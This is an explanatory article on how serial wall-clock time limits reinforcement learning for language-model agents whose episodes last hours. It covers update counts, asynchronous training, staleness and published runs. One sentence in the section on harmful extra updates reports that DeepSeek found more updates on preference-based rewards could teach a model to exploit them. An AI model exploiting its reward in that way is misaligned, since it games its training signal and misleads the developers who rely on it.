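# Serial wall-clock time as a limit on reinforcement learning with hours-long episodes

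## What is a policy update, and why do long episodes delay it?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an optimiser (the program that adjusts the model) changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first stage of training on text. Much of the early work used tasks that a model answers in one go, such as competition mathematics problems. Developers now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running code, editing files or browsing the web. An agent's attempt can take hours, and the grader can usually score it only at the end. A training run made up of such attempts has time for few rounds of learning, however many chips the developer owns. This limit is relevant to the dispute over whether AI progress will slow.

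### The training loop

Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, a guide to training agents, describes the training loop as two alternating operations. The current model produces a set of scored attempts, and the optimiser then uses them to compute a change to the weights.

One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is an episode (much of the literature says "rollout" or "trajectory"). The policy is the model as a chooser of actions. Given everything in the episode so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the current weights fix those probabilities. New weights therefore mean a new policy. A policy update is one change of the weights, which the optimiser computes from a batch of scored episodes. In its simplest form it reads

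θ_new = θ_old + η · g

where θ stands for the weights, g for the direction in which, judging by the batch, the average score rises, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a learning rate of 0.000003. Developers keep the steps small because g is a noisy estimate from a limited number of episodes, and because it is only a good guide close to the weights at which the optimiser computed it. A large change in behaviour normally takes many updates, one after another.

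Computing g requires determining which episodes to reinforce. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model attempts each task several times. Attempt i receives the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), where r_i is its score and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the update makes the model more likely to produce above-average attempts and less likely to produce below-average ones. DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a batch of 512 episodes.

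Episodes are on-policy data if they come from the policy that the optimiser is about to change, and off-policy data if they come from an older or different policy. An update changes the probabilities of some of the choices the model made in earlier episodes, so those episodes become a slightly inaccurate guide to how to improve it.

### One synchronous update

The straightforward way to keep all data on-policy is synchronous training, in which each update waits for every episode in its batch to finish, and no new episode starts until the update is done. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed such updates for a small agent with 8 billion parameters as it learned software engineering tasks. The training used 32 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) and batches of 128 episodes.

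To begin an update, their system started a sandbox for each episode, a sealed-off environment in which the agent could run code without disturbing the other episodes. This took 15% of the total time. The agent then worked through its task in turns, writing a command and waiting for the result before writing the next one. The writing alone took 54% of the time. After the grader scored the episodes, the optimiser's step took another 23%. The new weights then went out to the chips that generate text, and the next batch could begin. The whole cycle averaged 366 seconds over five updates that ran without trouble, and 513 seconds over five others in which some sandboxes failed to start in time.

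Write L₁ to L_B for the durations of the B episodes in a batch, each including its grading, and U for the optimiser's own time, including the transfer of the new weights. If there are enough chips to run all the episodes at once, the interval between two updates is

Δ = max(L₁, …, L_B) + U

In this formula, update time depends on the longest episode in the batch, not the average. One eight-hour episode in a batch of ten-minute episodes makes the update take eight hours. GRPO cannot avoid this delay, because the optimiser cannot compute a group's mean reward until every episode in the group has finished.

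Such stragglers are normal. *Heddle* (2026) reports that a coding agent's slowest episode took more than four times as long as its median one. The spread in length can be much wider, even when there are no tools to wait for. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the longest response in a batch was 25 to 32 times the median length. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trains on a very broad mix of agent tasks and reports in *Forge* that episodes take from seconds to hours.

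The end of a batch is therefore spent mostly waiting for a few long responses. In the traces of *BatchGen* (2026), a batch began with 256 responses on 16 GPUs, and the last eight or fewer took up 30–80% of the generation time. *Seer* (2025) reports that this long tail takes up to nearly half of the time. On mathematics and database-query tasks, *TIDE* (2026) found that 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step were lost to idle and poorly used GPUs.

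These figures combine lost computing power with lost time, which need to be considered separately when episodes are long. A developer can recover much of the computing power by giving idle chips other work, but that doesn't shorten the wait. *RollPacker* shortens the wait with a scheduler that starts more tasks than the batch needs, keeps the first ones to finish, and queues the slow ones until there are enough to fill a batch of their own. Most updates then contain only short episodes. Together with other improvements, this cut training time by a factor of 2.03 to 2.56 compared with veRL, a widely used training framework. The method depends on most tasks being short, because if every task takes hours, every batch will be slow however the tasks are sorted.

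According to *Seer*, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training, despite the wait, because it converges better and gives steadier rewards. For agents, the preference seems to have shifted. Wolfe writes that most developers train them asynchronously, running episodes and updates at the same time.

### Serial time and the T/L count

More chips can't finish an eight-hour episode in one hour because its steps depend on each other. The model needs each token before it can choose the next, and the agent has to wait for the result of each tool call. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ProRL Agent* that a typical episode contains dozens of these calls, so small delays add up, and that grading takes from a few milliseconds to the several minutes needed to run a full set of software tests. All of this is serial time, meaning elapsed time taken by steps that must follow one another,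 which extra chips working in parallel cannot shorten.

Total computation is different from the number of policy updates that can be made one after another. Suppose a baker wants to improve a recipe, and a loaf takes four hours from mixing to tasting. With one oven, the baker can make three loaves in a twelve-hour day, using what each tasting teaches to improve the next loaf. With a hundred ovens, the baker can make three hundred loaves and compare a hundred variants at each tasting, which surely helps, but the day still has time for only three rounds of baking and tasting.

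If a job needs W chip-hours of computation and its longest chain of dependent steps takes D hours, then running it on P chips takes at least the larger of W/P and D hours. Adding chips reduces W/P but not D.

In synchronous training the chain runs through the slowest episode of every batch. A run of duration T, with episodes of duration L, has room for at most

T / (L + U) ≤ T / L

updates. Take a run of 90 days, which is 2,160 hours. With 8-hour episodes it has room for 270 synchronous updates, and with 10-minute episodes for 12,960. The optimiser's time hardly matters in the first case and does matter in the second. If U were 84 seconds, as in the *RollArt* measurement, the counts would be 269 and about 11,400.

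L must be the length of the slowest episode. If eight hours were the median length and the slowest episode took 32 hours, the 90 days would allow 67 updates.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers, a task that can take it more than 12 hours. At 12 hours an episode, 90 days allow 180 updates. They judged training on full episodes "infeasible", partly because it allows so few updates and partly because a single score at the end of such a long attempt gives little information about which steps were good. Instead, they cut episodes off at a time limit. A limit of two hours, for example, raises the count to 1,080 updates. But nearly all episodes then ended at the same time, so grading requests piled up and the chips that generate text sat idle until Liu and colleagues had them start on the next batch early.

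A run can make more than T/L updates in two ways, but neither gives it more than about T/L feedback cycles. A feedback cycle is the time from starting an episode to learning from its result.

One way to get more updates is to split each round of episodes into batches. *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them at random into 16 batches, and made an update on each. With 8-hour episodes, 270 rounds of collection would then give 4,320 updates. But all 16 batches come from the policy as it was before the first update, so the later updates are slightly off-policy, and the data don't reflect any change in the model's behaviour until the next round. Strictly, T/L counts rounds of collection, and it equals the number of updates only when each round is used for a single update.

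The other way is asynchronous training. If new episodes start every few minutes, some finish every few minutes too, and the optimiser can make an update each time enough have arrived. Yet an 8-hour episode that starts now delivers its lesson in eight hours, and an episode that draws on that lesson from its first step delivers its own result eight hours after that. Over 90 days at most 270 such links fit end to end, under any schedule. (The word "about" is there because real runs mix tasks: the model can go through many more cycles on the ten-minute tasks among them, and some of what it learns there may carry over to the long ones.)

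### Why the run cannot simply last longer

If the number of policy updates is T/L, the obvious way to get more of them is to increase T, and developers have been lengthening their runs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the trend will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

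The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A developer who starts later gets better hardware and better algorithms, and can overtake a rival who started early and is still running. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate g. A run of duration T has to start T earlier, on equipment that is worse by the factor e^(−gT), so the computation it delivers per dollar is proportional to

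T · e^(−gT)

which is largest at T = 1/g. With hardware progress alone, at their rate of 0.281 a year, the best length is 3.6 years. Any other reason to wait shortens it. Adding progress in algorithms brings it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well brings it to 6.5 months, or 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips in the middle of the run. Epoch AI later put in faster algorithmic progress (a factor of 3 a year, with 1.35 for hardware) and left budgets out, which gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

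*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a study from a 2023 mentorship programme in which Sevilla took part, concludes with more than 95% confidence that developers did not behave this way in the past. In a set of 95 past runs, the average run used a GPU 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones from the same year, though they should have if developers were trading run length against hardware quality. New chips come out every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few months often gains nothing. The chips also keep their value after the run, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the model assumes.

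This is strong evidence about how developers chose, but weaker evidence about how long a run can sensibly be. The longest run in the set lasted six months, which contradicts only the tightest bound proposed at the time, 5.4 months, and the study calls the others plausible. Sevilla and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection, arguing that laboratories need not calculate anything as long as those that train for much too long fall behind. However, the data predate the current generation of agents, and nine months is better treated as a soft limit than as a strict one.

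The model treats chips and time as interchangeable, but a run with long episodes that is short of serial time can't trade one for the other. Cheaper chips would let it run more episodes in parallel but not complete more feedback cycles, so it has less to gain from waiting for them. Dropping hardware from the formula and keeping only the threefold yearly progress in algorithms gives 1/ln 3 of a year, or about 11 months. This adds little time, and it assumes that algorithms which save computation also save rounds of learning, which Epoch AI's estimate does not measure.

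With 8-hour episodes, a run that used the full nine months for reinforcement learning would still have time for only about 820 synchronous updates, compared with 270 in 90 days. It would need nearly twelve years to complete the 12,960 updates that ten-minute episodes allow in 90 days.

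## How many updates do published training runs make?

Published training runs range from 90 to 10,400 updates, so the 270 updates in the 8-hour example would be low but within that range. The highest counts come from training on mathematics problems that the model answers in a single response, where an update can take about a minute. Totals for large agent runs are much harder to find.

Frontier laboratories rarely publish the number of updates in their training runs. When reasoning models were less than a year old, Epoch AI noted that most frontier developers had disclosed relatively little about how they train these models, with DeepSeek the main exception. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch had to rely on a chart from the launch, which showed ten times the training compute of the earlier o1 but gave no hard information on the absolute scale. Even a compute figure would not determine the number of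 updates, because the same compute can be used for many small updates or a few large ones.

### The published numbers

Most of the evidence therefore comes from developers that release their models openly and from research studies. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics with a recipe they call ScaleRL. Their paper, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also gives figures for ProRL, an earlier long run on a small model.

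Three sources cover agents. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Prime Intellect trained on a mixture of short problems, web research and software repair. It also describes a small research agent that the company trained to test one of its environments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers a model that NVIDIA trained in 21 environments at once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on sessions with real users.

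| Run | Tasks | Updates | Elapsed time | Time per update | Episodes per update | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mathematics, code, logic | 10,400 | 198 hours | 69 seconds | 512 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | Mathematics | 7,400 | – | – | 2,048 prompts | Khatri and colleagues |
| ScaleRL, Llama-4 Scout | Mathematics | 7,100 | – | – | – | Khatri and colleagues |
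| ProRL | Mixed reasoning | about 2,000 | – | – | batch of 64 | Khatri and colleagues, second-hand |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning problems | 90 | – | – | 512 | Epoch AI, second-hand |
| INTELLECT-3 | Short problems, web research, software repair | – | – | about 1,500 seconds | 4,096 | Senghaas and colleagues |
| Small research agent | Web research | 122 | – | – | 512 | Senghaas and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Super, first stage | Short problems and tool use | – | – | – | 4,096 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
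| Composer, live training | Coding with real users | – | – | about 5 hours per round | – | Jackson and colleagues |

Dashes mark missing figures. The 69 seconds for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is simply 198 hours divided by 10,400.

Khatri and colleagues measure their runs in GPU-hours (100,000 for the first and 50,000 for the second), a unit of compute rather than elapsed time. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, the first run would take 195 hours on 512 GPUs, or 95 seconds per update, and 49 hours on 2,048 GPUs, or 24 seconds per update.

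An update of INTELLECT-3 took about 22 times as long as one of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mostly because of batch size rather than the agent tasks. INTELLECT-3 used eight times as many episodes per update, on slightly fewer GPUs (480 against 512). Its GPU time per episode was about 2.6 times as high, and even this figure is rough because the models and chips differ. Senghaas and colleagues kept their generating chips constantly busy by starting a new episode whenever one finished, and found that output grew in proportion to the number of machines. The 1,500 seconds per update therefore mostly reflects how many chips they had. More chips would have shortened it, but would not shorten the eight hours in the example.

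More updates do not necessarily mean more learning. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) compared batches of 32 and 128 episodes for training an agent that browses the web visually, with other settings unchanged. The smaller batches allowed four times as many updates per hour. That run reached a test reward of about 0.38 several hours earlier, but both runs were at about 0.40 after about 10 hours. Since most of the advantage disappeared, each small-batch update must have contributed much less to learning.

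The live training of Composer comes closest to the 8-hour example. Each round collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new model for regressions and releases it. At five hours a round, 90 days allow 432 rounds. Jackson and colleagues say the data are noisy and need large batches, which is one reason they can accept so few rounds. When they compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are useful for a model already in service, but much smaller than developers expect from a full training run.

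### Optimiser steps, weight releases and rounds of data

In reports, "step" can mean an optimiser step (a policy update), a weight release or a round of fresh data. A weight release is when the chips that generate episodes receive new weights. A round of fresh data is a set of episodes collected after the model has learned from the previous set. The three counts are equal in the simplest synchronous training, but in most large runs at least one differs from the others.

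*Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, separates the quantities that produce the difference. One is the number of episodes collected before the generator's weights change, n_batch. Another is the number used for a single optimiser step, n_minibatch. Each release then covers

n_batch / n_minibatch

optimiser steps. With DeepSeek's 16 steps to a round, the 10,400 updates of DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from only 650 rounds of data, at about 18 minutes a round.

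The 8-hour run's 270 rounds are 42% of 650 rounds, but only 2.6% of 10,400 optimiser steps. Comparing rounds with rounds is more appropriate, though it slightly favours the 8-hour run. Sixteen small steps on one round can move the model further than a single step, so a developer with 270 rounds would probably want to split each round into several steps too. Khatri and colleagues tried both one and eight optimiser steps per batch in the same kind of recipe.

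Updates are simpler to count for *Nemotron 3 Super*, because NVIDIA made one optimiser step on each batch of 4,096 and sent out the new weights as soon as they were ready. That batch size applies to the first stage, which mixed different tasks. NVIDIA trained on full software engineering tasks in a separate stage, because those episodes take much longer to generate and would have delayed the others.

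New weights also take time to reach the machines that generate episodes. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an earlier Prime Intellect model, these machines were spread around the world and sending them the weights was slow, so they worked with weights that were two or more updates old. When the trainer has made a hundred updates, the generating machines may not yet have used the last few.

Rounds have no clear boundaries in asynchronous training, so *Magistral* adds a third quantity, the number of episodes in progress at once (n_async). A typical episode is generated by about n_async / n_batch versions of the policy. Senghaas and colleagues also changed the weights in the middle of episodes when training INTELLECT-3, and they discarded any episode generated by more than eight versions. With an update every 25 minutes, that rule limits episodes to a little over three hours. An 8-hour episode would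 span about 19 updates and be discarded.

A developer could relax the rule or update less often. But the rule does mean that INTELLECT-3's pace, which would give 5,184 updates in 90 days, is not evidence that a run with 8-hour episodes could make as many. The actual run must also have made fewer, because Prime Intellect spent two months on its cluster in total, including the supervised training that came first and experiments. Two months of reinforcement learning alone would have allowed only about 3,500 updates at 1,500 seconds each.

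### Were the models still improving?

Several runs ended while the model was still improving, so their published update counts seem closer to a lower bound on how many updates would be useful. INTELLECT-3's rewards and benchmark scores were rising at the last update, and Senghaas and colleagues expected substantial further gains from simply continuing the run, particularly on agent tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows steady improvement throughout training on software tasks, both in the average attempt and in the best of several.

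ScaleRL gives a more exact picture. Khatri and colleagues fitted the success rate R on held-out problems to the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C the compute spent so far and C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent b sets how steep the climb is. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it predicted the remaining 50,000 closely.

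With a fixed batch size and episodes of similar length, compute is roughly proportional to the number of updates, so the formula also shows how much a shorter run would lose. With b = 2, close to the value in some of the 16,000-GPU-hour runs, the model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Cutting the updates to a quarter in a run that ends at four times C_mid would therefore lose nearly half of the improvement. The same cut in a run that ends at sixteen times C_mid would lose about 6%. This curve is for mathematics problems, and whether agents with hours-long episodes follow it is an open question.

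Some runs level off and then improve again when the developer changes the training conditions. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, at first limiting its reasoning to 8,000 tokens. The model's accuracy fell and took 1,000 to 2,000 updates to recover. After the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 55% to 62% within 500 updates and then levelled off. A run of 270 updates would have ended during the recovery in the first stage, though it might have captured much of the gain in the second. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also improved sharply at about update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled its length limit. Later updates in such runs partly serve to adapt the model to a changed task, so the total is a poor estimate of how many updates any one stage needs.

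More updates can also do harm. The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 had 1,700 updates, but DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400, because it had found that more updates with these rewards could teach the model to exploit them. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that when a developer has few tasks and must reuse them many times, the agent's behaviour can become too uniform, and it stops finding new solutions. For such a developer, the supply of tasks may limit training before elapsed time does.

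### The guess of a hundred updates

The most specific guess about hard agent tasks comes from a reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The blog's essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated the cost of training on one hard software engineering task. It assumed 100 to 1,000 episodes at $0.10 to $1 each, with a question mark after the number of episodes. The reader thought the cost was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, and guessed that laboratories want "on the order of 100 steps of RL" with around 100 episodes in each, or 10,000 episodes in all. The reader added that 10 steps would seem surprisingly few.

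The essay and the reader may be counting different things. A hundred updates is a natural length for a whole run, and a run normally spreads its episodes over many tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times on average with 16 attempts each time, or about 26 attempts per question. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice. Compared with these runs, the essay's 100 episodes is a lot for one task. The reader's 10,000 episodes is very few for a whole run, since INTELLECT-3 would use that many in less than three updates.

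A hundred updates is a plausible number for a training run, though. Phi-4-reasoning was trained with 90 reinforcement learning updates, and Prime Intellect's small research agent with 122. Both had first been trained on worked examples, which must have left less for reinforcement learning to do, and neither was meant to advance the state of the art. Serious agent runs may go on for longer. Cursor's engineers found that a faster, less exact form of arithmetic made training break down after roughly a hundred updates, and they would have had little need to fix this if their runs ended there.

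How far a hundred updates go also depends on how many of them teach the model anything about the hardest tasks. In group-based methods such as GRPO, a task contributes nothing to an update if every attempt at it gets the same score. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the model makes n independent attempts, the chance of a mixture of successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Explore More, Drift Less* calculates the chance of at least one success on a task that the agent solves 5% of the time. The chance is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. A developer with time for only a hundred updates has good reason to make each group of attempts large, but the reader's batches of 100 would fit only three groups of 32.

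The guess matters because the number of rounds a model needs limits how long its episodes can be in a run of fixed length. In 90 days of synchronous training, 100 rounds could last 21.6 hours each, including the optimiser's time. The 650 rounds of DeepSeek-R1-Zero could last 3.3 hours each. If every one of its 10,400 updates had needed fresh data, each round could have lasted only about 12 minutes.

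## Can updates continue while long episodes are still running?

Updates can continue while long episodes are running, as long as the optimiser doesn't wait for any particular episode. A run with eight-hour episodes can make an update every ten minutes if enough episodes overlap. But each update draws on episodes that began many model versions earlier, and the overlap doesn't increase the number of complete feedback cycles.

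### Overlapping episodes and updates

Asynchronous training divides the chips into two groups that work at the same time. The generators run the model to produce episodes, and the trainer runs the optimiser. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on a training framework, describes a loop of this kind:

1. The generators keep many episodes in progress and start new ones as others finish.
2. Each finished episode goes into a queue with its score.
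3. When the trainer needs a batch, it takes episodes that have already finished and computes an update.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators, which pause briefly to load them and then carry on.

A slow episode takes as long as before, but other episodes run alongside it and the trainer works on those that are ready.

How many episodes must overlap follows from Little's law, a result from the theory of queues. In a steady state, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they leave it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. For episodes this gives

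concurrency = completion rate × L

Episode length does not limit how often updates can happen, but longer episodes require more of them to run in parallel. Updating every Δ on a batch of B episodes requires B/Δ episodes to finish per unit of time. If each episode takes time L, then B · L / Δ episodes must be running at once. With batches of 512, eight-hour episodes and an update every ten minutes, that is 512 × 48 = 24,576 episodes.

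Over 90 days the asynchronous run would use about 6.6 million episodes, compared with 138,000 for 270 synchronous updates on batches of the same size. If a developer could run only 512 episodes at once, 64 would finish each hour, enough for one full batch every eight hours or a batch of about 11 every ten minutes. So if all episodes are equally long, asynchronous training yields no extra data from the same number of running episodes. It does let a developer use extra chips to make more updates, whereas synchronous training could use them only for larger batches.

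If episode lengths differ, asynchronous training also produces episodes faster at the same concurrency. It produces B episodes in the time of an average one, whereas synchronous training has to wait for the slowest. When the slowest takes four times the average, episodes can arrive up to four times as fast.

### 12,960 updates but 270 feedback cycles

At one update every ten minutes, a 90-day run makes 12,960 updates, less the 48 that would fall in the first eight hours, before any episode has finished. While an episode runs, the trainer keeps changing the model. By the time the episode ends, the policy that began it is out of date by about

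k = L / Δ

versions, which is 48 in the example. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, give the maximum lag in their system as the longest generation time divided by the time per update, rounded up. Garg and Li (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a talk by two founders of the company Applied Compute, use the same ratio to plan training runs.

Here L is the duration of the individual episode, so a 32-hour straggler would already be 192 versions behind when it finishes. The ratio also leaves out the time a finished episode waits in the queue for the trainer, and an hour of waiting would add six versions. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness from this wait from the staleness that builds up during generation.

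The limit of about 270 feedback cycles still holds when updates continue during long episodes. The first update comes at hour 8 and uses episodes that began at hour 0. The second comes ten minutes later and uses episodes that began ten minutes after the start. The first 48 updates all use episodes that began before the first update. The 49th, at hour 16, is the first that can use episodes started after an update. Each later group of 48 updates has the same eight-hour delay, so the 12,960 updates form 270 successive groups of 48.

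Piché and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system. They write that with very large computing resources, the shortest possible generation time and the delay in feedback from the environment would determine the speed of learning, and using the hardware better would no longer help much.

### When new weights arrive in the middle of an episode

An asynchronous system needs a rule for episodes that are still running when the trainer releases new weights. It can let them finish under the old weights, pause them and resume them later, or switch them to the new weights mid-episode. Most systems combine one of these methods with a cap on staleness.

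Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II: ROLL Flash*, set the cap through a number α, the most versions by which the current policy may be ahead of the policy that started an episode. ROLL Flash, their system for training reasoning models and agents, therefore holds at most (1 + α) batches in its buffer. AReaL, which Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, built at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, applies a similar rule before it starts each new episode:

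⌊(M − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + α

where M is the number of episodes started so far, including the new one, i is the current version number, and the brackets mean rounding down. After i updates the trainer has used i · B episodes, so at most (1 + α) · B can be running or waiting.

With long episodes, this cap also limits the number of updates. By Little's law, (1 + α) · B episodes that each take L can supply at most (1 + α) · T/L batches over a run of length T. With eight-hour episodes and 90 days, α = 2 allows 810 updates and α = 8 allows 2,430. Reaching 12,960 would take an α of about 47. Garg and Li explain that at the limit, the trainer has to delay its next update until the outstanding response finishes, leaving its chips idle.

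Lu and colleagues nevertheless found that α = 2 was usually enough for full speed. In one set-up on mathematics problems, training was 28% faster than synchronous training with α = 1 and 64% faster with α = 2, and higher values gave no further speedup. *ReFlow* (2026) likewise reports that the gain in throughput from allowing more staleness quickly diminishes. These results come from systems with a fixed set of chips, where allowing a little staleness stops slow responses from holding up the rest. They don't show that α = 2 would be enough for a developer who has added chips to get frequent updates from episodes that all take eight hours.

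Changing weights mid-episode also makes the model's KV cache out of date. The cache stores intermediate results for all the text the model has read and written so far, and those results depend on the weights. When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts every running response, discards its cache, recomputes it with the new weights and continues from the same point. *Laminar* (2025), a report on a competing system, objects that this takes GPU time at every update without advancing any episode. In the example, AReaL would rebuild an eight-hour episode's cache about 48 times. Even so, Fu and colleagues measured higher generation throughput than when the generators waited for the longest response before changing weights, by 12% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 17% for one with 7 billion.

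PipelineRL pauses generation just long enough to load the new weights, then continues the unfinished text using the cache computed with the old weights. Piché and colleagues call this an in-flight weight update. In their tests, the model's output matched the newest policy's only slightly less closely with the old cache than with a recomputed one.

With in-flight updates, one episode contains output from many versions of the model. Garg and Li give a small example in which, at training time, the first words of a response are three versions old, the middle words two and the last words one. The table counts versions the same way for an eight-hour episode with an update every ten minutes. The last column adds a one-hour pause halfway through, as when a system sets an unfinished episode aside and resumes it later.

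| Part of the episode | Old weights throughout | In-flight updates | In-flight updates and a one-hour pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 48 versions old | 48 | 54 |
| After 2 hours of work | 48 | 36 | 42 |
| After 4 hours | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| After 6 hours | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Last ten minutes | 48 | 1 | 1 |

In-flight updates roughly halve the average age but leave the opening of the episode as old as before. They also let some lessons spread faster than they would if the model could only change once in each of the 270 cycles. A result that arrives now can change how the model handles the last hour of episodes that are already seven hours old. Within an hour, the model can therefore test a better way of finishing a task, though from situations that older versions created. Testing a better way of starting the task still takes eight hours.

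Khatri and colleagues compared this continuous scheme with the older practice of making several updates on each round of data. The continuous scheme learned faster and reached a higher ceiling on their fitted curve, and few other design choices affected that ceiling. They attribute this to the data staying closer to on-policy. Maximum lags of 4 and 8 versions worked equally well, but those tests used mathematics problems, and the result may not hold for a lag as large as 48.

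Agents pose a further difficulty because their sandboxes change as they work. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) tried a framework that sets slow episodes aside and resumes them later. The sandbox has to be preserved during the pause, and the new policy has to continue from half-finished edits that an older policy made. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to their run's low success rate, though they did not test it separately.

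### Waiting for the rest of the group

GRPO brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training removes, because the trainer can't use any attempt until every attempt in its group has been scored.

Garg and Li report the timing of 32 responses to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the responses were ready in 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80. If the slow ones fell at random, the chance that a group of 32 contained at least one would be 1 − 0.99³², or more than a quarter. A delay that affects one response in a hundred would then hold up more than one group in four. (In practice slow responses probably cluster on hard problems, which would reduce the number of groups affected.)

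The trainer can work on other groups in the meantime, so chips don't have to sit idle, but the finished attempts get older. If 15 of 16 attempts at a task take eight hours and the last takes 32, the 15 wait 24 hours and fall another 144 versions behind.

Lu and colleagues shortened the wait by treating the attempts at one task as separate jobs that can run on different GPUs. With 64 tasks and 16 attempts at each, generation time fell from 149 to 81 seconds. For agents, they also started more episodes than they needed (nine groups of 17 instead of eight groups of 16) and stopped as soon as enough had finished. This cut training time by a further 7% to 16%. Starting extra episodes protects a run from sandboxes that hang or fail, but it doesn't shorten the remaining attempts.

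### Measured speed-ups

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system, and Lu and colleagues compared ROLL Flash with ordinary synchronous training. Each comparison used the same number of GPUs on both sides.

| System and task | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL, mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.77 |
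| AReaL, mathematics, 7 billion | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.27 |
| AReaL, programming, 14 billion | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.23 |
| AReaL, programming, 32 billion | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.64 |
| ROLL Flash, household tasks in a text world | 13.4 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.72 |
| ROLL Flash, software engineering | 10.2 hours | 5.7 hours | 1.81 |

In the AReaL experiments, each asynchronous run made the same number of training steps as its synchronous counterpart, between 60 and 250, and the asynchronous models scored about as well or slightly better. The largest speed-up depends partly on the baseline. It is 2.77 times over AReaL's own synchronous version, but 2.27 times over veRL, which was faster than that version.

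The ROLL Flash figures combine several improvements. On software engineering, Lu and colleagues first let the GPUs work on other episodes whenever one was waiting for its sandbox, which cut the synchronous run from 10.2 to 8.3 hours. Overlapping training with generation cut it to 6.1 hours, a speedup of about 1.4 times from the overlap alone, and the spare episodes cut it to 5.7.

Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 128 GPUs and reached the same rewards about twice as fast as with the alternating scheme. They limited that scheme to 32 updates per round of data because training diverged at 64. They estimated the alternating scheme's speed from smaller measurements instead of running it at full scale, so the factor of two is approximate. Almost all of the gain came from processing more episodes per hour, since the model learned about the same amount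 per episode.

A factor of around two is far below the 48 in the example because these experiments held the number of chips fixed and only used them more efficiently. Their episodes were also much shorter, mostly single responses or agent tasks that take seconds or minutes. The experiments are good evidence that overlap works, but weaker evidence about runs in which an episode spans dozens of updates.

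### Matching generators to the trainer

Chen and colleagues treat the whole system as a queue with a producer and a consumer. The generators produce episodes at a rate equal to their concurrency divided by the time per episode, which is Little's law again. Only some of these episodes are useful, so the effective rate is

acceptance rate × concurrency / L

The trainer uses episodes at a rate equal to the batch size divided by the time per step. If this is faster than the generators produce them, the trainer runs out of episodes and waits. If it is slower, the queue grows and episodes wait longer before they are used.

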